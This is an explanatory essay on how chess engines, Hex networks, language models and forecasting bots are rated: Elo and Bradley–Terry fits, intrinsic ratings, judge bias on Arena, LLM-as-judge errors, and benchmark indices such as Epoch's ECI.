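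A normal engine list would probably not include such an opponent, because a program that could beat only Stockfish would lose to nearly every other engine and Pohl would soon drop it.

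## Measuring against perfect play and by the quality of moves

A perfect player never turns a won position into a draw or loss, or a drawn one into a loss. Games against such a player could reveal weaknesses that no ordinary player in the pool exploits, and its rating would give the scale a fixed top. Nobody has a perfect player for full-size chess or Go, but programmers have written them for a few smaller games.

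### Hex, where the top of the scale is known

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones fixed its rating at zero and measured self-taught networks against it.

Jones trained networks of many sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. Every version played 1,024 games against every other version for the same board, half with each colour. The best versions then played 128 games against MoHex and scored about 50%, which is the most any player can expect to average against a perfect player when the two swap colours.

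The ratings followed the same pattern on every board. Below a certain amount of training computing power, the networks played no better than random. Above it, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 500 rating points until the best networks reached zero. Doubling the computing power therefore added about 150 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 70%. Each step up in board size multiplied the computing power needed for perfect play by seven.

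Jones compares this to a game in which each player draws random numbers, with more draws in proportion to their computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the computing power would win two thirds of the time, which is close to the result in Hex. The resemblance is only rough, because a tenfold advantage would be worth exactly 400 points in that game, compared with 500 in Hex.

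The fixed zero is most useful when a program stops improving. Every training run levelled off eventually, and the smaller networks did so below zero. On a scale without a fixed top, a network that has reached its own limit looks the same as one that plays perfectly. Jones could tell them apart because perfect play was set at zero. A network stuck at −300 would score only 15% against a perfect player, while one at zero could not improve further. The trend of 500 points per tenfold increase also has to end at zero.

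The bottom of the scale is less certain, because only the best networks played MoHex, and the other ratings come from games between related networks. Jones writes that the distance from random to perfect play grows by 500 points with each step in board size, but the fitted curves in the same paper imply about 270.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros ran similar experiments with Connect Four, which has a perfect solver, and Pentago, which has a nearly perfect one. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), they found the same kind of relation between rating and computing power, so the relation isn't unique to Hex.

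Chess and Go have far too many positions for anyone to do the same. Chess tables give perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces and take up 140 terabytes, but a game starts with 32 pieces.

### Rating the moves instead of the results

When no perfect player is available, a strong engine can still evaluate each move. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who also investigates suspected cheating in chess, uses such evaluations to calculate what he calls intrinsic ratings.

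In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Regan and Haworth used the engine Rybka 3 to score up to 50 moves in each position. They left out the first eight moves of every game, repeated positions, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. The loss from a move is the score of the best move minus the score of the move played.

People lose more per move when the position is already uneven. Players rated 2600 lose about 0.06 pawns per move in level positions, but 0.12 when they are 0.75 pawns ahead. The model therefore shrinks losses in uneven positions. If a mistake reduces a player's advantage from half a pawn to zero, the model counts a loss of 0.41. If it reduces the advantage from three pawns to two and a half, the model counts only 0.13.

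The next step turns the adjusted losses into probabilities. Let p₀ be the probability that the player chooses the best move, and δ the adjusted loss from some other move. The probability of that other move is

p = p₀^a, where a = exp((δ/s)^c)

The probabilities of all the moves must add up to one, which determines p₀. The numbers s and c describe the player. A small s means the player notices small differences between moves, and a large c means the player rarely makes big mistakes. The table applies the formula to an invented position with three legal moves. The values of s and c come from *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, by Regan, Macieja and Haworth, which fitted them to players rated 2700 and 1600.

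| Move | Adjusted loss in pawns | Chosen by a 2700 player | Chosen by a 1600 player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 68% | 60% |
| Slightly worse | 0.1 | 31% | 32% |
| Bad | 0.5 | 0.7% | 8% |

The stronger player finds the best move only a little more often, but plays the bad one less than a tenth as often.

To connect s and c to ratings, the researchers took games in which both players were close to the same rating, such as 2500, and found the values that best matched their moves. They then calculated how much a player with those values would lose per move on one common set of positions. This expected loss fell from 0.0883 pawns at a rating of 2200 to 0.0572 at 2700, and a straight line through the results gave

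rating = 3571 − 15,413 · (expected loss per move)

To rate anyone else, one fits s and c to that player's moves, calculates the expected loss on the common positions, and puts it into the formula. Using the same positions for everyone matters because some games are harder to play well than others.

An intrinsic rating doesn't require opponents with known ratings, so it can put people and engines on one scale even if they never play each other. It also uses more data from each game, which has dozens of moves but only one result. The margins of error are still wide. For the 12 main games of the 2016 world championship match, Regan estimated Sergey Karjakin's level at 2890 ± 125 and Carlsen's at 2835 ± 135.

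### Extending the line to perfect play

A player who never made a mistake would have an expected loss of zero, for which the formula gives a rating of 3571. But the line comes from players rated 2200 to 2700, so this estimate is 871 points above the range of the data. Regan has since repeated the analysis with much larger collections of games in *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), *A Strange Horizon* (2019) and the University at Buffalo seminar notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025).

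| Year | Measure and curve | Rating at zero loss or full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | expected loss, straight line | 3571 |
| 2016 | unadjusted loss, straight line | at most 3200 |
| 2016 | adjusted loss, straight line | about 3400 |
| 2019 | adjusted loss, straight line | under 3300 |
| 2019 | adjusted loss, quadratic curve | about 3500 |
| 2019 | agreement with the engine's best move, quadratic curve | about 1950 |
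| 2025 | adjusted loss, straight line | 3193 |
| 2025 | agreement with the engine's best move | over 5000 |

Several of these lines and curves fit the human data almost perfectly. In 2016, the lines for adjusted and unadjusted losses were both excellent fits to nearly three million positions, yet they put perfect play about 200 points apart. A good fit between 1000 and 2800 is therefore little help in choosing between answers far above that range. Regan himself calls the figure of 1950 ludicrous, and noted that some of the others put existing engines above perfection.

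The human ratings behind the fits can also change. In the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 3*, Regan applied FIDE's 2024 correction of low ratings to games from 2010 to 2019. After the correction, agreement with the engine fitted a straight line well, which it hadn't before, but the adjusted loss fitted a straight line less well.

Regan also argues for a ceiling without extending a line. Suppose a top engine, with a little randomness so that nobody can prepare a trap for it, would score at least 10 to 15% against any opponent. By the Elo formula, no opponent could then be more than about 300 to 380 points above it. In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), Regan applied this to TCEC's ratings, where Stockfish had 3226, and got a ceiling of 3500 to 3600. In 2025 he thought it plausible that Stockfish 17 could score 25% against anyone, which would put the ceiling in the 3800s. The reasoning is the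 same as for the draw cap, but the percentages are guesses, since nobody can test an engine against every possible opponent.

Peter Gerdes objected in a comment on the 2017 post that perfect play is not the way to get the highest rating. In a drawn position, a perfect player can choose any move that keeps the draw, including one that makes the opponent's task easy, so it might draw with Stockfish repeatedly. A player seeking a high rating would instead look for positions that Stockfish plays badly. Regan replied that his ceiling covers every possible opponent, including one that exploits Stockfish as well as possible. This answers the objection to the ceiling, but "the rating of perfect play" could still refer to the perfect player or to the one that exploits Stockfish, and their ratings might be far apart.

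### When the player is stronger than the judge

One can also apply the method directly to engine games instead of extrapolating from human games. But if the player searches further ahead than the engine judging its moves, that engine may score a worse move higher and count the better one as a mistake. Even a perfect player would then appear to make errors, and its intrinsic rating would be too low.

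Regan and Haworth estimated that Rybka 3, at the search depth they used, played at a level of 2650 to 2700, below the best human players. Regan's more recent work uses engine analysis with a strength of about 3100 to 3200, and he considers estimates above 3100 unreliable without other evidence.

Engine ratings from Regan's earlier survey show the effect. Chess 4.7 had an intrinsic rating of 2120 in 1978, Deep Blue 2850 in 1997 and Hydra 3160 in 2005, a plausible record of progress. But Junior got only 2995 in 2013, and Jonny got 2970 in 2015 for a tournament in which it scored 7 out of 8. Regan acknowledges that the method "is really measuring similarity to Rybka 3".

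Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, rated a set of engine games from 2007–08 at 2985 and games from TCEC in 2013 at 3083. The order is right, but when they left out the moves after move 60, the gap shrank from 98 points to 40.

The choice of measure can even reverse the order. In 2017 DeepMind published ten of AlphaZero's wins against Stockfish 8, and Regan had two engines judge the moves:

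| Judge | Agreement with AlphaZero | Agreement with Stockfish | AlphaZero's average loss | Stockfish's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo 11.2 | 59.5% | 68.5% | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| Stockfish 8 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 0.023 | 0.024 |

Both judging engines agreed more often with the loser's moves, but calculated a smaller average loss for the winner. Ten hand-picked wins can't show how strong AlphaZero was, but they show that agreement with a traditional engine is a poor measure of strength at this level. Top engines agree with each other on only about 75% of moves, so a player who matched one of them on every move would not necessarily be perfect.

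The rating at zero loss does not seem to be just the judge's own rating, although a reader of the 2016 post suggested that it is. Regan put the judge's strength at about 3000, while the lines reached zero loss at 3200 and 3400. Stronger judges had also generally lowered the estimate, but they should have raised it if the reader were right. The method can still distinguish human play from computer play in most cases, but it cannot rank today's best engines.

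### Signs of a ceiling in chess

Game results are better evidence for a ceiling. If engines are close to perfect, extra thinking time should improve their results very little, and they should draw nearly all their games from level positions.

In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass (2026) writes that doubling an engine's speed used to add about 70 rating points in chess but now adds almost none for the top engines. The strength of Kominek's neural versions of Stockfish also levelled off when they played copies of themselves with larger and larger search budgets.

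*Doubling of time control* describes an earlier test with Komodo 9.3, which used 3,000 games from 1,500 openings. In the same discussion, Laskos estimated that at a CCRL rating of 3700 to 3800, Komodo would gain nothing from doubling its time and would draw every game against itself. He later withdrew some of his more general claims about the relationship between ratings, draws and thinking time.

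But shrinking gains don't prove that a ceiling is near. Belle, a chess machine of the 1970s and 80s, gained about 200 points for each extra half-move of search at first, but less beyond a depth of seven. Belle was only about as strong as a human master, so its gains began to shrink far below perfect play. Guid and Bratko studied more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the shrinkage also depends on how good the engine's evaluation is and on which side is ahead. An engine may gain little from more time because it keeps misevaluating the same kinds of positions.

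High draw rates also suggest this. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, and top engines draw the great majority of their long games from balanced openings. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) examined a variant of chess in which pawns move only one square at a time. In AlphaZero's games against itself, White's score fell from 51.6% at one second per move to 50.3% at one minute. The paper suggests that this variant, too, may be a draw with perfect play.

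But a draw can contain mistakes. Even Crafty, a much weaker engine, occasionally draws against Stockfish, so drawing with a top engine doesn't require near-perfect play. Two copies of AlphaZero may also miss the same winning chances.

Go shows no comparable sign of a ceiling. Regan notes that AlphaGo Zero's rating was more than 1,500 points above the best human Go players, while AlphaZero's chess rating was less than 700 points above the best human chess players, and attributes the difference to draws in chess.

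### Close to perfect from which positions?

The evidence from draws and doublings mostly concerns the normal starting position and others that are about level. A player can make many small concessions from these positions and still draw, so today's engines may rarely make a mistake that changes the result. Other positions leave less room for error. In Pohl's test from unbalanced openings, Torch still gained a good deal from extra thinking time, so Blass's "almost none" could be badly wrong for such openings even if it is right for balanced ones.

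Game pairs make it possible to count some mistakes without knowing the best moves. With perfect play, an opening always leads to the same result, either a draw or a win for the favoured side. Two perfect players would therefore draw both games of a pair or win one each. If one engine wins the pair, its opponent must have made at least one mistake that changed the result of a game.

Most of the pairs on Pohl's list had a winner. In the first half of TCEC's season 29 superfinal, Reckless lost eight pairs and Stockfish lost one, so each made at least that many decisive mistakes, even with two hours on the clock. The true numbers are probably higher, because tied pairs can contain mistakes too.

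In solved endgames, researchers can count an engine's mistakes exactly. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller tested Leela on millions of these positions in which a wrong move could change the result. With a strong network and a small search of 400 simulated lines per move, Leela made no mistakes with three pieces on the board. With four pieces, it made 714 mistakes in 20.6 million positions, or about one in 29,000. Larger searches corrected most of these mistakes, but in one position with a pawn against a rook, Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move.

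Positions with seven pieces are among the simplest in chess, but some wins from them take more than 500 moves, and Regan wrote in 2017 that no engine of the time would find many of those moves without endgame tables. Such positions almost never come up in play, so an engine could misplay all of them without losing rating points.

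## Rating AI systems when a judge decides who won

Anyone who knows the rules of chess can tell who won a game between Stockfish and Leela, even without understanding the moves. This is why people could keep rating engines for twenty years after humans could no longer beat them.

Most tasks people give language models have no rules that determine a winner. If two models each explain a proof or draft a contract, a judge has to decide which answer is better. Testers can still compute Elo ratings from the verdicts, but the ratings then depend on the judge as well as the models.

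### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known ratings of this kind come from Arena, which the research group LMSYS started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company, called first LMArena and then Arena. A user types a request and gets answers from two anonymous models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the user has voted. By 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

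Arena treats each vote as a game and fits all the ratings at once with the Bradley–Terry model, much as Ordo does for engines. An AI model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes several adjustments from July 2025 onwards. Votes on models that appear often count for less, so popular models don't dominate the fit, although near-copies can still shift the other ratings. Arena also removes many repeats of common requests (about 10% of all votes), conversations in which users try to identify the model, and votes from people who seem to choose arbitrarily.

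Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. LMSYS (2024) therefore introduced style control, which adds terms for style to the rating gap that predicts each vote:

D = R(A) − R(B) + g₁·x₁ + g₂·x₂ + …

R(A) and R(B) are the models' ratings. Each x is a difference between the two answers, such as in length or in the number of headings, bold phrases or list items. The fit estimates the weights g together with the ratings. If voters usually prefer the longer answer whichever model wrote it, length gets a positive weight, and models that write long answers lose the rating points they gained from length. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emotional tone and emoji. Length had a weight about eight times that of headings, and correcting for all of these features moved Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick down the ranking.

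The method corrects only for things that someone has noticed and measured. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from battles inserted into ordinary chats, and found two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias. None of the style terms measures whether an answer is true. Length also partly reflects substance, since a thorough answer has to be longer than a careless one, and Arena concedes that deciding what to correct for is partly a matter of interpretation.

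### What an unreliable judge does to a rating gap

Suppose model A's answer is better than model B's for 90% of requests, which converts to a rating gap of 382 points, and the judge identifies the better answer with probability 0.7. A gets the vote on 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of requests where its answer is better and the judge picks correctly, plus 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% where its answer is worse and the judge picks wrongly. This total of 66% converts to a gap of only 115 points.

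| Judge's accuracy | A's share of the votes | Apparent gap | Largest gap possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 382 | no limit |
| 90% | 82% | 263 | 382 |
| 80% | 74% | 182 | 241 |
| 70% | 66% | 115 | 147 |
| 60% | 58% | 56 | 70 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the gap if A's answer were better every time. At an accuracy of 50%, every gap disappears.

A judge who is right 70% of the time produces the same results as one who is always right for 40% of requests and tosses a coin for the rest. So, as with the coin-toss games in the self-play example, the rating gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C doesn't equal the gap between A and C.

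If p is the true win rate, q the share of the votes and a the judge's accuracy, a tester who knows a can undo the compression:

p = ½ + (q − ½)/(2a − 1)

With 66% of the votes and an accuracy of 0.7, this gives back 90%. But if the tester wrongly believes the accuracy is 0.75, the result is 82%, and at 0.65 it is an impossible 103%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies a related correction to model judges. It includes the judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate of a system's performance, and allows those rates to differ between kinds of output.

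Random errors don't change the order of the models as long as the judge does better than chance. But if the judge becomes less accurate as the models improve, progress would seem to slow down even if it continued at the same pace. For example, if the judge is right 80% of the time about weak models and 60% about strong ones, a true gap of 382 points would appear as 182 points between weak models and 56 between strong ones.

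### A bias that more votes don't remove

Judges can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Suppose A's answer is better for 70% of requests, but B's is more polished for 80%. Voters check the substance for 40% of requests and otherwise choose the more polished answer. If quality, polish and whether voters check are independent, A gets 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40% of the votes. A should be 147 points ahead based on the quality of its answers, but the rating list puts B 70 points ahead.

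The margin of error is about ±70 points with 100 votes, ±7 with 10,000, and ±0.7 with a million. More votes make the rating more precise, but they don't correct for a judge's preference for polish. Checking for cycles or rating gaps that don't add up may not reveal this bias, because models can differ in polish as consistently as engines differ in strength.

Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025 with the experimental Maverick. The organisers said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". They then added the version Meta had released to the public.

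It is hard to know how often voters choose the worse answer. Surge AI, which supplies training data for models and so has an interest in the question, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If Surge's judgements are right, the votes are about as reliable as coin tosses. But coin tosses would give every model the same rating, and Arena's ratings differ by far more than their margins of error. The votes must therefore reflect some difference between the models, though not necessarily a difference in accuracy.

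### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million votes and 243 models. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Their main criticism was that companies could test many private versions of a model and publish the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4.

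Part of the advantage is luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that this difference is within the margins of error of about 20 points for each copy. A company that could choose would still publish the higher rating. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would on average be rated about 20 points too high.

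How much companies gain in practice is disputed. The paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objected that the result depends entirely on how much scores vary in the simulation, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Lucky promotions raised Leela Zero's self-play ratings in a similar way, but those points stayed on the scale.

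New votes do not remove real differences between the versions. LMArena argues that any lasting gain has to come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best version is good. This holds if voters prefer better answers, but if they prefer polish, a company that tests 27 versions will tend to pick the most polished one, and new votes will not remove its lead. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that LMArena did not address unpublished scores in its first reply.

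Singh and colleagues also found that companies with many models on the site receive much more of its data. They estimated that OpenAI got 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together got 29.7%. To test the effect of this data, they trained versions of one model with different amounts of it. Raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result doesn't show a gain in human votes, because ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed requests judged by a language model. The experiment still shows that a model can win much more often under a particular judge without improving much on other tasks.

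Arena has since changed some of its rules. In the October 2026 version of *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it promises to publish a list of retired models. If a company tested a model privately before release, the score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. But companies may still test several private versions and withdraw them, and Arena shares those results only with the company. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time. Arena also sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks.

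### Judges that know less than the systems they judge

Language models now do much of the judging. In July 2026 Arena introduced rankings by models trained on its users' votes (Arena's *Product Changelog*). These models have probably learned the voters' biases too. Researchers test such judges with questions that have known answers.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), one model at a time graded the others on HELM, a collection of standard tests. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Judges often make the same mistakes as the models they grade, so they accept those wrong answers.

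As an extreme case, suppose a judge answers 70% of the questions correctly and accepts only answers that match its own. A perfect model would score 70%, and an exact copy of the judge would score 100%.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares judges' verdicts with those of a panel of judges that had the correct answers. Most judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but accepted too many wrong answers. A small Llama model was lenient with every model it judged. The larger Qwen2.5-72B caught weak models' mistakes well but became lenient as the models it judged got stronger. A judge can be lenient with a strong model and also underrate it, by accepting its mistakes on some questions and rejecting its correct answers on others.

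In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges graded answers more accurately when they had answered the same question correctly themselves. This may be partly because some questions are easier both to answer and to grade. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) measures judges' accuracy separately under eight conditions, including factual errors, omissions, and the length and order of the answers, and finds that judges with high overall accuracy can have narrow weaknesses. Other researchers have modelled how a weaker overseer's chance of success falls as the system it oversees gets further ahead in rating.

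Using several judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Since November 2026, Arena's index of misbehaviour by AI agents has used judges from several companies and counted a failure only when most of them agree, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70% when they all make the same mistakes.

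The engines that Regan used to judge AlphaZero's wins also agreed more often with the loser, but the game results showed who had played better. Researchers can check model judges similarly if they have an answer key. For questions that no person can answer, they would need another check, such as a program that tests code or verifies a proof.

### Game Arena

Game Arena, which Google's data science site Kaggle launched in August 2025, avoids judges by having general language models play games against each other. In chess, the models receive the position as text and play without an engine. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google promised more than a hundred games between each pair of models, but the organisers' later announcement, quoted by Chessdom, mentions only "40+ matches per pairing".

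The published chess ratings have used different scales:

| List | How the level is set | Top model | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | estimated human rating | o3 | 1686 |
| September 2026, ten models | internal scale | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 |
| November 2026, 39 models | weakest model at 0 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 |

The second row comes from *Game Arena* (2026), which covers models available that February, and the third from *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026). Ratings in different rows can't be compared, so the table doesn't show that models have become slightly worse at chess since 2025. If the organisers added a model 200 points weaker than the current last one, Gemini 4 Carbon would rise to 1848 without playing any better.

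The gaps on the November list are more informative. Gemini 4 Carbon is 188 points ahead of the second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gives it an expected score of 75% against that model. The 95% interval for Carbon's rating runs from 1608 to 1687, and no judge's taste affected the results. Engine testers would notice, though, that the models did not think for equally long. Gemini 4 Carbon used about 16,300 tokens (pieces of words) per turn, while Claude Fable 5.2, 333 points behind, used about 2,200.

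The models all favoured the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers added a version of the contest to test how well models adapt early in the game. They also used Stockfish to see where games were lost, since it is far stronger than any of these models and therefore a good judge of their moves. They found that the weaker models' chances declined steadily as the game went on.

### What a chess rating says about other abilities

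The rules settle who is better at chess, but people who rate general models usually want to know about more than that. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) shows that a model trained on chess can far outplay much more general systems. Over seven rounds of training, the rating of a language model called Queen rose from 1782 to 2697, more than 600 points above OpenAI's Sol and more than 450 above Google's Gemini. Each model played only 32 games, against eight engines, so the margins of error are probably more than 100 points, but the gaps are much larger.

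Queen's rating is based on Leela networks whose strength on Lichess is known, so it isn't comparable with Game Arena's either. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) surveyed earlier papers on chess-playing language models and found that no two used the same tournament setting.

There are reasons besides special training to be careful with these ratings. On the November list, Gemini 3.7 Flash is 84 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 and costs about a sixth as much per turn, but few people would choose between them for legal or medical work on that basis.

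A wider range of games should help. By November 2026 Game Arena had ten, including checkers and Dots and Boxes. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* presents the party game Werewolf as a test of social deduction and poker as a test of handling risk. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf in January 2026, and also led the ten models in chess. Success in two such different games could reflect a general ability, or it could mean that Google trained its models more on games than its rivals did. Game results alone can't separate these explanations. Someone would also have to give the same models other kinds of work and check what they produce.

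## Building a general capability scale beyond human reference scores

Testers already check AI models on many kinds of work besides games, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or automatic scoring. A benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models fail almost all of it and, within a few years or even months, the best models get almost all of it right. As a result, there may be no single benchmark on which a model from 2023 and one from 2026 both get informative scores.

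### One scale from many tests

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, merges about 40 benchmarks into a single number called the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a·(C − D)))

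A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores rise from nearly 0% to nearly 100% over a short stretch of the scale, while a mix of easy and hard tasks gives a gentler curve.

A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once so that the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. The missing scores do little harm if enough models have taken tests of different difficulty. When a model has taken both an easy old test and a hard new one, its two scores indicate how much harder the new one is. That links the models that took only the old test to those that took only the new one.

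As with Elo, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. So does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues did this without human scores, by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch AI's published index also uses no human score to set its scale, and instead gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

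### How the index compares with Elo

The formula has the same shape as Elo's, with a benchmark in place of the opponent, but each benchmark has its own slope, while Elo uses one slope for every pairing. This is a special case of the model by Bertrand and colleagues, with a separate consistency for each benchmark and every AI model's consistency set to 1.

Benchmarks have an advantage over engines as opponents because they stay the same. Leela Zero's rating rose quickly because each network only had to beat the previous one, but an AI model gains on the ECI only by doing better on the tests. But developers can prepare for a fixed opponent. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks that AI companies report results on with those they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, which is less than three months of progress and could easily be chance.

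A benchmark that models have nearly solved gives less information about their relative ability, much as a match does when nearly all the games are drawn. The table shows two models five ECI points apart on an invented benchmark with a slope of 0.1 per point.

| Weaker model's capability | Weaker model's score | Stronger model's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points below the benchmark's difficulty | 4.7% | 7.6% | 2.9 |
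| equal to it | 50.0% | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 20 points above | 88.1% | 92.4% | 4.3 |
| 40 points above | 98.2% | 98.9% | 0.7 |

If the benchmark has 200 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about ±10 percentage points in the second row and ±2 in the last. The five-point lead is just detectable in the second row and undetectable in the last. Mistakes in the answer key make this worse at the top, because even a perfect model would lose points for correct answers.

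Harder questions restore the differences, as unbalanced openings do in chess. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes how test makers must choose between detecting small differences at one level of difficulty and covering more of the scale. A thousand questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences only near that level. Spreading them over many levels gives noisier results because each level has few questions.

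When two engines play from a new opening, their score counts immediately, but a new benchmark first needs a place on the scale, estimated from models that have also taken older tests. If nearly all of those models fail it, the fit can hardly distinguish a very hard test from an extremely hard one. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high for this reason.

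There can also be too few results linking the tests. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it rates a model, which helps, but a few unusual results can still shift the ratings of a whole group of models if no other results connect that group to the rest. According to an online summary called *Epoch AI*, Anthropic runs its own version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It uses the same formula, but few results connect the internal tests to the public data, so the two versions are in effect separate rating pools and their scores aren't comparable.

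Near-identical benchmarks affect the index just as near-identical engines affect engine rating lists. The fit uses each benchmark's average score rather than answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

Models with the same overall score can also be good at different things. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall capability and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which are more useful to someone choosing a model for one of those fields.

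### What a five-point lead means

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 that month, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous high of 169. On the invented benchmark, a five-point lead corresponds to anything from less than one percentage point to 12. The 62% in the table is the stronger model's score on a test where the other model scores 50%. It doesn't mean the stronger model would give the better answer 62% of the time, so we can't convert it into an Elo gap between the two.

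The lead is easier to express as time. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale. GPT-5 was 0.68 or 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the Sonnet release, and the same gap is 20 points on the published index. The best models were therefore gaining about 13 to 16 ECI points a year, so five points was about four months of progress.

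It is less clear that five points is the same step everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI calls the scale linear and says that, in theory, going from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as going from 100 to 110. But this depends on the choice of curve. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, the line fitted the scores about equally well. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, as they do for IQ. Stretching the scale above 160 and bending the curves of the hard benchmarks to match would leave every predicted score the same. The data are therefore much stronger evidence that Fable 5.2 is ahead than that its lead is as large as an earlier model's five-point lead.

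A high score also doesn't mean that a model's work is good enough to use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the organisation sets for employees.

The ECI can keep working after models outscore every human, because no human result enters the calculation. But it needs tasks that the best models still fail and whose answers a person or a program can check. For other kinds of work, testers would again depend on a judge.

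### Forecasting, where events decide

Forecasting questions don't need an answer key, because later events determine the answers. Each forecaster gives a probability beforehand and scores better the more probability they assigned to the outcome that occurred.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus compared their forecasts with those of the ten best bots. A year earlier, the professionals answered 96 of 348 questions.

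The professionals led by 20 points per question in that earlier contest. By summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) treats as a statistical tie. Metaculus normally calculates such points as 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the two sides' probabilities. If that applies here, a lead of 20 is like giving 61% to something that happened when the other side gave it 50%, and a lead of 0.26 is like giving it 50.1%.

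This comparison would still work if the bots pulled far ahead. A person who loses every game to Stockfish provides almost no information about the size of the gap, but a forecaster who is worse than a bot still gets a graded score on every question. However, no forecaster can do better than 50% on an event that really is a coin toss, so the differences between forecasters must shrink as they approach what anyone could know, just as the differences between engines would shrink near perfect play. Scoring also takes months because the events have to happen first.

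A forecasting scale can also use a model as its zero point. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus sets GPT-4o at zero on its continuous ranking of models and shows professional forecasters as one of the baselines.

Another contest, ForecastBench, uses superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, as its human reference. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results from July 2026. *The copier line* points out that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their underlying score had not changed since July 2024. The index fell because the organisers rescale it against an anchor, which had moved. Anyone who compared a new model's index with older figures would have underestimated the model's progress.

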